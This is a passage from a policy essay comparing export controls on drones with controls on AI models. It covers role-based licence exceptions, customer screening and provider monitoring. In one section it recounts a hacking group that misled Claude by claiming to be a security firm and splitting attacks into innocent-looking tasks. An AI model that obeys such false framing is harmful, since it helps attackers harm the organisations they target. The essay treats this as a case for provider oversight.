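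BIS estimated that about 1,010 shipments a year under the new entries would qualify for the exception and that about 50, or one in twenty, would need a licence application. It based these figures on rough assumptions about the size of the market, and the figures do not show whether the sales that should be examined are among the 50.

The exception also moved work from the government to exporters. One company complained that it would have to check whether foreign researchers worked for a government before discussing flaws with them. BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to do this, and kept the requirement. Several commenters asked when an exporter would have "reason to know" about unauthorised surveillance, but BIS declined to add to its general guidance on knowing one's customer. Under American export rules, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials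 can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to look. An exporter therefore cannot protect itself by not asking questions, but a customer who lies convincingly may still get the tool.

Encryption products have their own licence exception, so an exporter could have avoided the condition by adding encryption to a hacking tool and shipping it under that exception. BIS prevented this by adding the same condition to the encryption exception. Any exemption for harmless AI products would need similar protection against sellers who relabel a product to fit it.

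A test of permission could work better for hosted AI models than it does for exported software, because the provider could check permission directly at the time of use. Before a model searched a website for weaknesses, the provider could require the customer to place a code on the site, which only someone who controls the site can do. A seller of downloadable weights could check permission only before the sale, and the buyer could choose new targets afterward.

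### The recommender exemption

Current AI export control comes closest to exempting harmless roles in the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips. Data centres generally need a licence to supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, but the requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which predict what a person will want to buy, read or watch. In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security gives online retailers and social media companies as examples of users, and explains that "these functions do not pose the same national security threat" as other uses.

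The exemption is based on role, since it covers the same advanced chips that the rule otherwise restricts. These chips can rank shoes and, later the same day, train a language model, so a data centre that relied on the exemption would have to know which job its customer was doing.

A hypothetical example shows how much a customer could gain by cheating. A data centre rents a Chinese online retailer 10,000 chips, each with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. Together they have 48 million TPP, four times the rule's threshold. If the retailer secretly used them to train language models a quarter of the time, it would get 2.4 × 10^25 operations a year at peak speed. Real training might reach 40% of peak, or about 10^25 operations a year, which is more than twice Epoch AI's estimate of the operations used to train DeepSeek-R1.

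A data centre could try to stop a customer from training a language model while claiming to run a recommender, but no method is complete. It could ask the customer to sign a statement, which is easy to get but proves little. It could also monitor how the chips are used. Training a large language model keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, whereas requests for recommendations rise and fall with shoppers' habits. But companies also have to train their recommenders, and some now build them from the same kind of neural network as language models, so electricity use might not distinguish the two kinds of training.

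The data centre would learn much more if it ran the recommender software itself and let the retailer send only product data and requests, because the retailer could not then load a different program. Many large companies would refuse, because their recommenders are among their most valuable secrets. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, builds both recommenders and large language models, so the data centre could not tell from the customer's name alone which of the two the chips were being used for.

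Even a model that is used only to recommend content may harm some people. In 2024 the US Congress passed a law to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, partly for fear that the Chinese government could influence what the app recommended to Americans. The November rule exempts recommenders on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat as, for example, a model that helps to design weapons. The comparison is reasonable, but it depends on which threat officials have in mind.

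A change of job would at least have legal consequences, because the rule covers later changes of use. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule applies to whoever holds the chips, even a party that had no part in the original sale. If the hypothetical retailer switched its chips to language models, the data centre would presumably need a licence from then on. But it would first have to notice the change, or at least come across facts it could not lawfully ignore.

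#### Inspecting a place instead of a purpose

An earlier American scheme offers a stronger way to check. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let exporters supply advanced chips to approved foreign data centres without a licence for each shipment. As Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported, an approved data centre would have to certify the end use and might have to let American officials inspect the site. The approval could also bar it from supplying countries of concern with computing above set limits. A company could move the chips within a country only to another of its approved sites.

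This kind of inspection is easier than checking each customer's purpose, because inspectors can count chips and examine records in one known building. It works better for a large data centre, which is expensive and hard to hide, than for a model file on a laptop.

Physical facts can also expose a false claim about a role before the sale. A BIS list of warning signs for chip exporters includes a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling or floor space to run the chips it has ordered. A buyer without electricity for its chips may well be planning to resell them. Gormley and Speier's test of a drone buyer's ground equipment used the same logic. Someone who buys only model weights needs suitable computers, but no other comparable equipment that an exporter could ask to see.

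### Checking drones after delivery

Export officials can see some changes to a drone. Missiles hang under the wing, so an inspector who visits the airfield can tell whether the buyer has armed the aircraft. The United States sells unarmed drones on the condition that the buyer not arm them without American consent. France bought unarmed Reapers in 2013, announced in 2017 that it would arm them, and had bombs on them by the end of 2019, with American approval. The condition worked in that case, though a close ally was perhaps the buyer least likely to break it.

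A promise about missions is much harder to check. Of the four senses of "role", an inspection of the aircraft can establish the equipment fitted but not the actual use. A coastguard may promise to use a drone only against smugglers, but an inspector could not tell from the airframe whether it had also followed a political opponent home or found targets for another aircraft to bomb. To check the promise, the exporting government would need intelligence or flight records, and the buyer controls the records.

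The United States has also made limited use of the checks available to it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that the Commerce Department had checked end use in person for only about 1% of the 2,490 missile-related licences it issued between the 1998 and 2002 fiscal years. GAO also found that American companies could legally have sold parts without a licence to the New Zealand engineer who was building a cruise missile in his garage. The end-use rules of the time covered only certain projects and countries, and neither his project nor his country was among them.

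GAO returned to the subject in 2012, focusing on drones. The State Department monitored commercial sales and the Pentagon monitored sales between governments. Their programmes differed enough for similar drones to get different levels of oversight, so GAO recommended that the two departments bring their methods closer together.

Both audits are old, and the programmes may have improved since. Neither shows that many buyers cheated, but they suggest that a government which bases its licences on role should budget for inspectors, because a condition that officials check in only one case out of a hundred will deter few of the buyers who would otherwise break it.

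### Knowing an AI customer

A provider of hosted models can see what its customers do without traveling, but it may know very little about who they are. Anthropic cut off every user in June 2026, which suggests that it could tell little about their nationality.

Earlier export policy gave providers of hosted services little reason to check a user's nationality. BIS's view that cloud computing fell outside its export rules dates from 2009, according to a client alert by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also held that no export took place when foreigners used software on an American server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

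Collecting passports would solve only part of the problem. Many API customers are companies whose software passes on requests from their own employees or customers. An AI provider can find out that an airline holds the account, but it would have to rely on the airline to identify the person who typed the question.

Ownership is easier to establish than nationality, at least for companies. In September 2025 Anthropic barred customers more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places where it does not sell its services, such as China. It said companies from those places had been getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. If a Chinese company on an American blacklist opens a subsidiary in Singapore, checking who owns the subsidiary should reveal the connection, which checking its address would not. A chain of shell companies or a local partner with a 51% stake could still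 hide it.

In the chip trade, the chain of customers can lengthen quickly. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed International used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres in Southeast Asia and sold the computing capacity to large Chinese technology companies. Officials who looked only at the chip buyer's location would have seen a data-centre company in Southeast Asia, so they also needed to know who its customers were.

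BIS now expects chip sellers to look further down this chain. Its warning signs include a cloud company that cannot affirm that its users are headquartered outside China. A January 2026 rule on chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026) required the recipient to screen its customers rigorously and prevent unauthorised remote access. These measures depend on the cloud company's honesty and competence, since BIS rarely sees the company's customers directly.

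Customers can also lie about who they are to get access. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with its models, in order to distil their abilities. Anthropic's sales ban had not kept the companies out, but Anthropic eventually recognised what the accounts were doing from its records of their behaviour, which was better evidence than the identities their owners had given.

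### What a provider's records can show

An API provider can observe a model's role in the sense of its actual use, which a drone inspector can hardly check. The provider's records contain the customer's instructions, the model's answers and often the results of commands the model has run. If a company that claims to run a help desk starts asking about power-station controllers, the provider can find out within minutes.

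A hacking campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 is a useful test of whether a model's role can be defined and checked. Anthropic had detected the campaign two months earlier and believed that the Chinese state was sponsoring the group behind it. The group used Claude, Anthropic's model, to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. The hackers told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing defences. They also divided the attacks into small tasks that looked innocent on their own.

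The campaign is evidence that a stated role can't be trusted, but also that a provider can check actual use. The hackers' false statement of use fooled the model, so a licence based on it would have been worthless. But the records allowed Anthropic to discover the actual use, close the accounts and warn the victims. A government that had sold the hackers an aircraft or a set of weights would have had no such records. Anthropic still made the discovery after some of the break-ins, and any attacks it missed would not appear in what it reported.

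Monitoring large numbers of customers also produces many false alarms. Suppose a provider has a million business accounts and 100 of them are planning attacks. A monitoring system that catches 95% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers would flag 95 attackers and about 10,000 honest customers, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would belong to an attacker. The provider would have to investigate further before closing accounts. Penetration testers would be especially likely to be wrongly flagged, because their requests look like attacks.

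Records have other limits. A provider can see that a customer asked for a list of software flaws, but not whether the customer went on to repair or exploit them. A careful attacker can divide a job between several providers so that none sees enough to recognise it. Some business customers pay for the provider to keep few or no records, often for good reasons such as medical confidentiality. Unlike a government inspector, the provider also earns money from the customers it is watching. An export rule that relied on these records would probably need to specify how long providers must keep them and when officials may examine them.

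None of this is available once a customer has the weights. SIPRI notes that export authorities can see transfers of software and models much less easily than shipments of goods, so enforcement relies on methods such as specialised audits with digital forensics. An auditor might find proof on the exporter's computers that a file was sent abroad. To learn what the buyer did with it, the auditor would need access to every machine holding a copy, and the buyer could have made another copy before the visit.

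A government could make a condition on use more credible by allowing weights to be exported only to approved data centres, where they would stay on named machines and the seller could see the records. This would combine the 2024 inspection scheme for chips with API-style monitoring. But buyers would lose much of what they want from owning the weights, such as privacy and the freedom to alter the model without asking.

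## Suppliers outside the rules and the loosening of drone controls

A buyer who dislikes an exporter's conditions can look for another seller. Horowitz argued in 2017 that the missile regime's treatment of drones "simply shifts who supplies armed drones". American officials came to agree, and they loosened their own export practice in several steps between 2018 and 2025. Good evidence shows that other sellers took much of the market, but it is less clear that the 500 kg threshold was the reason.

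### Who sells drones now

China was the main new seller of armed drones in the 2010s. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann 2020, reprinted in Majalla) counted 18 countries that obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019. Eleven of them bought from China, while the United States supplied only one, France. Nine of China's eleven customers were not democracies when they first bought. Over the whole period, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones.

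Türkiye then overtook China. Data from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank that tracks transfers of military drones, show Chinese sales peaking in 2014 and Türkiye leading by 2021, according to UAS Vision's *CNAS Releases Open Source Dataset on Drone Proliferation*. All six countries that acquired military drones for the first time in 2022 bought the Bayraktar TB2. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye leads as top drone supplier* reports that CNAS counted 69 armed-drone sales by Türkiye, China and the United States since 2018. Türkiye made 65% of them, China 26% and the United States 8%. The count excludes Israel and Iran, so Türkiye's share of the whole market must be below 65%.

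Exporters rank quite differently in SIPRI's newest figures because these count drones instead of deals. *ΗΠΑ και Ιράν ευθύνονται για το 86% των παγκόσμιων εξαγωγών στρατιωτικών drones* (Δημητράτος, 2026), a report on a Greek defence news site, gives the figures for 2022 to 2025. The United States exported 7,592 drones and Iran 6,800, together 86% of a world total of 16,822. Germany followed with 1,000, Poland with 690 and Türkiye with 381. SIPRI counted drones weighing at least 150 kg and drones built to explode on their targets, but not commercial models or the small racing-style attack drones common in Ukraine.

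Exploding drones made up 97% of the total, so only about 500 of the exported drones were reusable. The TB2 accounted for 58% of Türkiye's orders, or about 220 aircraft, which may be around two-fifths of those 500. Türkiye therefore leads in reusable drones, while the United States and Iran lead in single-use drones.

About 83% of the world's drone exports went to the two sides of the war in Ukraine. Ukraine received 95% of the American drones, and Russia received 99% of the Iranian ones. The missile regime's threshold can have had little effect on these exports, because most of the Iranian drones were Shahed-136s, which fall far below 500 kg, and the United States would not have armed Russia under any version of the rule.

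In 2025, Iran exported 2,002 drones and the United States only 402, as the Trump administration reduced aid to Ukraine. But George, Djokic and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025*, also from SIPRI, that the United States became more secretive that year about its arms exports to Ukraine, so some deliveries may be missing from the figures.

The surge in exploding drones also weakens one of Horowitz's arguments. He argued that drones should be treated as aircraft because modern ones return to base, which is still true of the large drones in Category I. But nearly all the drones that states now export are meant to be destroyed on their first mission, and SIPRI (2026) observes that better guidance, engines and payloads are making such drones "more like short-range missiles".

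### How much of this the regime caused

The best evidence that strict rules sent buyers elsewhere comes from the Gulf. Kimball's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (2020) reports that the United States had refused Saudi and Emirati requests for drones able to carry large payloads. Both countries appear on Horowitz's 2017 list of states that had reportedly received armed drones from China. Türkiye may be another case. It began developing its own drones after it was unable to import American ones, according to Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Uncrewed military systems*.

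CNAS blames American adherence to the regime for the rise of Chinese and Turkish competition, and E-International Relations' *Kill Empowerment* argues that the regime helped China enter the market. A comparison with other weapons gives this some support. According to George and colleagues, the United States supplied 42% of the world's exports of major arms in 2021–25, against 5.6% for China and 1.8% for Türkiye. The American share of armed-drone sales was only 8%. That figure counts deals, while the 42% measures the volume of arms, but the gap is large enough to suggest that something specific to drones held American sellers back.

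The threshold is a poor explanation for Türkiye's success, however. Türkiye, the world's most successful exporter of reusable armed drones, is a member of the missile regime and was working within the rules. Its TB2 carries 150 kg and so belongs in Category II, which means any other member could have sold a similar drone after an ordinary case-by-case review.

Buyers had simpler reasons to choose the TB2. Crisis Group's *Türkiye’s Growing Drone Exports* (2024) finds that it generally costs less or performs better than its rivals, and that it had proved effective in Ukraine, Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh. *The Geopolitics of Drone Exports* (Tank, Funaiole and colleagues, 2025) adds quick delivery and lax export conditions. Chinese sales also rose, peaked and gave way to Turkish ones while the regime's threshold stayed the same, so the change in leading supplier must have had other causes.

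Even if the missile regime had never covered drones, other American policies would probably have kept the United States from making many of the sales that China made. A 2015 policy required buyers of American military drones to obey international humanitarian and human rights law, and not to use the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. China required much less of its buyers. Nine of its eleven customers were not democracies, so the United States might have turned several of them away. *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann 2022) reports that both security threats, such as terrorism, and a country's type of government influenced whether it acquired armed drones.

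The American reading of the rule may also have reduced sales. Ford complained that most governments and observers treated the strong presumption of denial as a ban, although the Guidelines allow exceptions. South Korea eventually got its Global Hawks, the first in December 2019, before Washington changed its policy.

#### Building to just under 500 kg

Some manufacturers kept selling by designing drones to stay below the threshold. Horowitz reports that the announced payloads of the armed drones China exported, including the CH-4B, tended to be just under 500 kg, and that nobody could verify those figures. Israel Aerospace Industries offered India a version of its Heron TP with a payload of 450 kg, while Israel's own version was a Category I system. Lawfare's *Preventing the Proliferation of Armed Drones* reports that the American company General Atomics designed the Predator XP as a Category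 II drone after requests from the United Arab Emirates.

Horowitz saw this as gaming the system, since a difference of 50 kg hardly matters to a drone's military value. But if the regime is meant to stop the spread of aircraft that can lift a crude nuclear warhead, a drone that really cannot carry 500 kg is a success. Officials have to trust the maker's figure, however, and a buyer who received a "450 kg" drone with the same wings and engine as the full version might be able to load more.

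The threshold probably cost American companies some sales of large drones, especially in the Gulf, but price, delivery times and the conditions attached to American weapons seem to explain more of the shift to other suppliers.

### The American rule loosens

The United States first tried to change the rule for everyone. It gave the other members a white paper on drones in 2017 and proposed the speed test at a meeting of technical experts in March 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service. Ford says that members then discussed the idea at five technical meetings and two plenaries, and that American diplomats repeatedly adjusted it. The United States proposed a revised version at the Auckland plenary in October 2019.

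A single member can block a change, and at least one did. Ford gave "a bellicose geopolitical revisionist" as an example of a member that could hold up a sensible reform, presumably meaning Russia, though he did not name any country.

On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would treat Category I drones slower than 800 km/h as Category II. Kimball names the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk as aircraft affected by the change. The Predator was probably in Category II already, so the change mattered mainly for the other two. American officials could now consider an application to export a Global Hawk without a strong presumption of denial.

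Some restraints stayed in place. The United States still refused to export factories for Category I drones, and it kept its commitment to notify the other members before Category I transfers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Change to the License Review Policy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) applied the policy to drones licensed by the Commerce Department from 12 January 2021. The rule also covered controlled parts and technology for such drones, including drones made abroad. Drones intended to deliver weapons of mass destruction still faced a strong presumption of denial. The bureau expected only about 20 more licence applications a year, because few commercial American drones were large enough to be affected. Most of the affected aircraft were military drones, which the State Department licenses.

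The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy, then modified American practice under the regime again in January 2025 through National Security Memorandum 28. The second Trump administration went further. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, reports that the State Department announced on 15 September 2025 that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. An unnamed official told Reuters that the aim was for American companies to lead the drone market, which the official thought the United States had been giving up to Türkiye and China.

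The 2025 policy may also help sellers of fast, jet-powered drones, since neither Kuramitsu nor the Congressional Research Service mentions a speed limit in it. Officials now consider each sale under the general American policy on arms transfers, where the spread of weapons of mass destruction is one concern among others.

The Annex never changed. A Global Hawk is still a Category I aircraft under its definitions, and the other 34 members can keep applying the strong presumption of denial to their own exports. The United States could not get consensus to loosen the controls, so it loosened them for American aircraft by reinterpreting the rules.

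#### Sales and objections

Some large sales followed. By November 2020 the administration had notified Congress of armed-drone sales to Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates, and was pressing India to buy too. India signed a contract for 31 MQ-9Bs, a newer variant of the Reaper, in October 2024. In spring 2025 Saudi Arabia asked for more than 100 MQ-9s, and Reuters expected the September policy to allow that sale to proceed.

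There is little sign yet of a wider recovery. Small Wars Journal counts 1,959 drones bought by African countries, including 587 from China, 325 from Israel, 291 from Türkiye and 247 from the United States. Only 29 of the American drones came after 2020. These figures are an imperfect test, because large purchases take years and the threshold never applied to small drones. But they fit a prediction that Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, made on the day of the 2020 announcement. She said the change would not open markets that China and Israel already dominated, because buyers increasingly wanted smaller drones that the strict rule did not cover.

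Alternatively, the rule may have caused the losses and been lifted too late to reverse them. A country that has built its own drone industry, or trained its crews on Chinese aircraft, has less reason to switch back. The African figures are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

Stohl objected mainly that the United States had undermined a global regime and would encourage others to ignore it. Senator Bob Menendez warned that deadly American weapons would go to human rights abusers, and Kimball pointed to Saudi and Emirati air strikes on civilians in Yemen. Menendez's concern is serious, but the regime exists to limit the delivery of weapons of mass destruction, so any protection it gives civilians from ordinary bombs is incidental.

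The evidence on weapons of mass destruction themselves is thin. The Congressional Research Service calls the effects of the new policy uncertain. It notes that the research organisation RAND, in studies from 2014 and 2018, played down the danger that buyers would turn drones into cruise missiles, and that it is unclear whether any country is trying to do so.

A government can still refuse to export drones that a loose rule would let it export. Kuramitsu cites a Reuters report that the United States had not sold or given large drones to Ukraine, for fear that Russia would capture the technology. That decision came years after the speed test and was unrelated to the regime's threshold.

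### Two rules based on flying time

In 2026 the United States and China both revised controls that classify drones by endurance, or how long they can stay in the air. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), published in January, covers non-military drones. China's rules took effect on 18 November. Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry, the customs administration and a department of the Central Military Commission issued them jointly. The details here come from Chen's *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (2026).

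| Endurance | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes to under 1 hour, if stable in strong gusts | No licence for most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement | Simplified certificate for each shipment |
| 1 hour to under 3 hours | Licence or exception needed for nearly every destination | Simplified certificate, if stable in strong gusts |
| 3 hours or more | Licence or exception needed for nearly every destination | Full licence |

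The American rule cites "broad foreign availability" as a reason for easing controls on drones with the shortest flights. Before January, exporters could send these drones without a licence only to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. BIS argued that consumers could now cheaply buy capabilities that once gave armies an advantage. It expected the whole rule to save only about 30 licence applications a year.

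The Chinese reasoning is similar. Wang Yanan, the editor of a Beijing aerospace magazine, told Chen that some drones that were once fairly sensitive are now common in farming and power-line inspection. But the two governments require full licensing at different flying times, one hour and three hours, which suggests that there is no obvious flying time at which a drone becomes dangerous.

Both rules cover much smaller aircraft than the missile regime does. A drone that cruises at 60 km/h travels 60 km in one hour and 180 km in three, well short of the 300 km that would put it in Category II. The rules still don't cover many weapons, such as the small attack drones that soldiers steer into vehicles and trenches in Ukraine, which commonly fly for less than half an hour.

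An American licence exception now lets exporters send certain cargo drones and crop sprayers to close partners, provided that the aircraft cannot carry 500 kg for 300 km, which is the regime's own threshold. China controls sprayers only when their tanks hold more than 80 litres, four times the figure in the Annex. China is not a member of the regime, although it agreed in 1992 to follow the Guidelines.

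One Chinese entry covers radio equipment that lets a single ground station control more than ten drones, a threshold based on the number of drones instead of the individual aircraft.

### Open-weight models as the other supplier

The nearest AI equivalent of a rival drone seller is a developer that publishes its weights. If a government refuses to license a closed model, the buyer can download an open one that may not be much worse. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

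Foreign availability is in some ways a stronger argument for loosening controls on models than on drones. Türkiye exported 381 drones in four years, and its factories had to build each one. A developer that publishes a model's weights makes the model available to every country at once, usually for free.

Buyers still need computers. A model with 3 trillion parameters, roughly the estimated size of Kimi K3, needs about 1,500 gigabytes of memory at half a byte per parameter, or at least 19 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A ministry or a large company could rent that many, but the cost might be inconvenient for a lone hacker.

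An airline that wants a help desk would probably lose nothing by using a model three months behind the best, but someone who wants the newest hacking skills would have to wait about half a year. A broad refusal to sell would therefore easily drive away harmless customers but only delay dangerous ones. The delay could still be worthwhile if defenders used the better model during that time to find and fix flaws.

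The pressure also depends on what the government refuses. A control on closed weights, like the deleted American entry 4E091, need not drive many customers to other suppliers, because most can still use the model through an API. Cutting off access, as the June 2026 order did, is closer to refusing to sell a Reaper drone. A customer who then downloads an open-weight model will run it without the API provider's filters or records. The exporting country also loses influence. The United States can withhold spare parts and ammunition from a drone buyer that breaks its promises, and an API provider can close an account, but these threats work only on existing customers.

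#### China's own restrictions

China's draft catalogue would leave this supply mostly open. It would restrict the weights of the country's largest models, but developers who publish their weights would get licences almost automatically.

Still, the draft would give Beijing a way to stop publication later. If it did, buyers elsewhere would have to rely on Ergo or something like it, and by Raschka's figures the general gap would grow from about three months to six. The market for models is more fragile than the drone market in this respect, because dozens of countries can build a useful drone but only a few companies publish weights close to the frontier. The leading one is subject to the Chinese government's decisions.

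#### How fast each threshold ages

The missile regime's threshold has lasted since 1985 because a crude nuclear warhead is still as heavy as it was then, but more aircraft used for ordinary work now exceed it. The American speed test lasted five years before a broader policy overtook it, more because of politics and competition than because of any change in how fast drones fly.

A training-compute threshold becomes less accurate over time. As computing gets cheaper, more harmless models exceed it, and as methods improve, developers can build dangerous models that fall below it. The American government removed 4E091 after 22 months without ever enforcing it, so nobody knows how long its threshold of 10^26 operations would have remained useful.

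A control on one particular model loses its value even sooner. Suppose a government refuses in early December 2026 to allow the export of the best closed model's weights. If the present gaps hold, an open-weight model will match its general ability by about March 2027 and its hacking ability by June or July. Even ordinary licensing is slow by comparison, since American departments have 30 days to give their views on an application, a third of the three-month lead in general ability. Officials would have to reconsider such a control every few months, whereas their predecessors could leave the drone threshold unchanged for decades.
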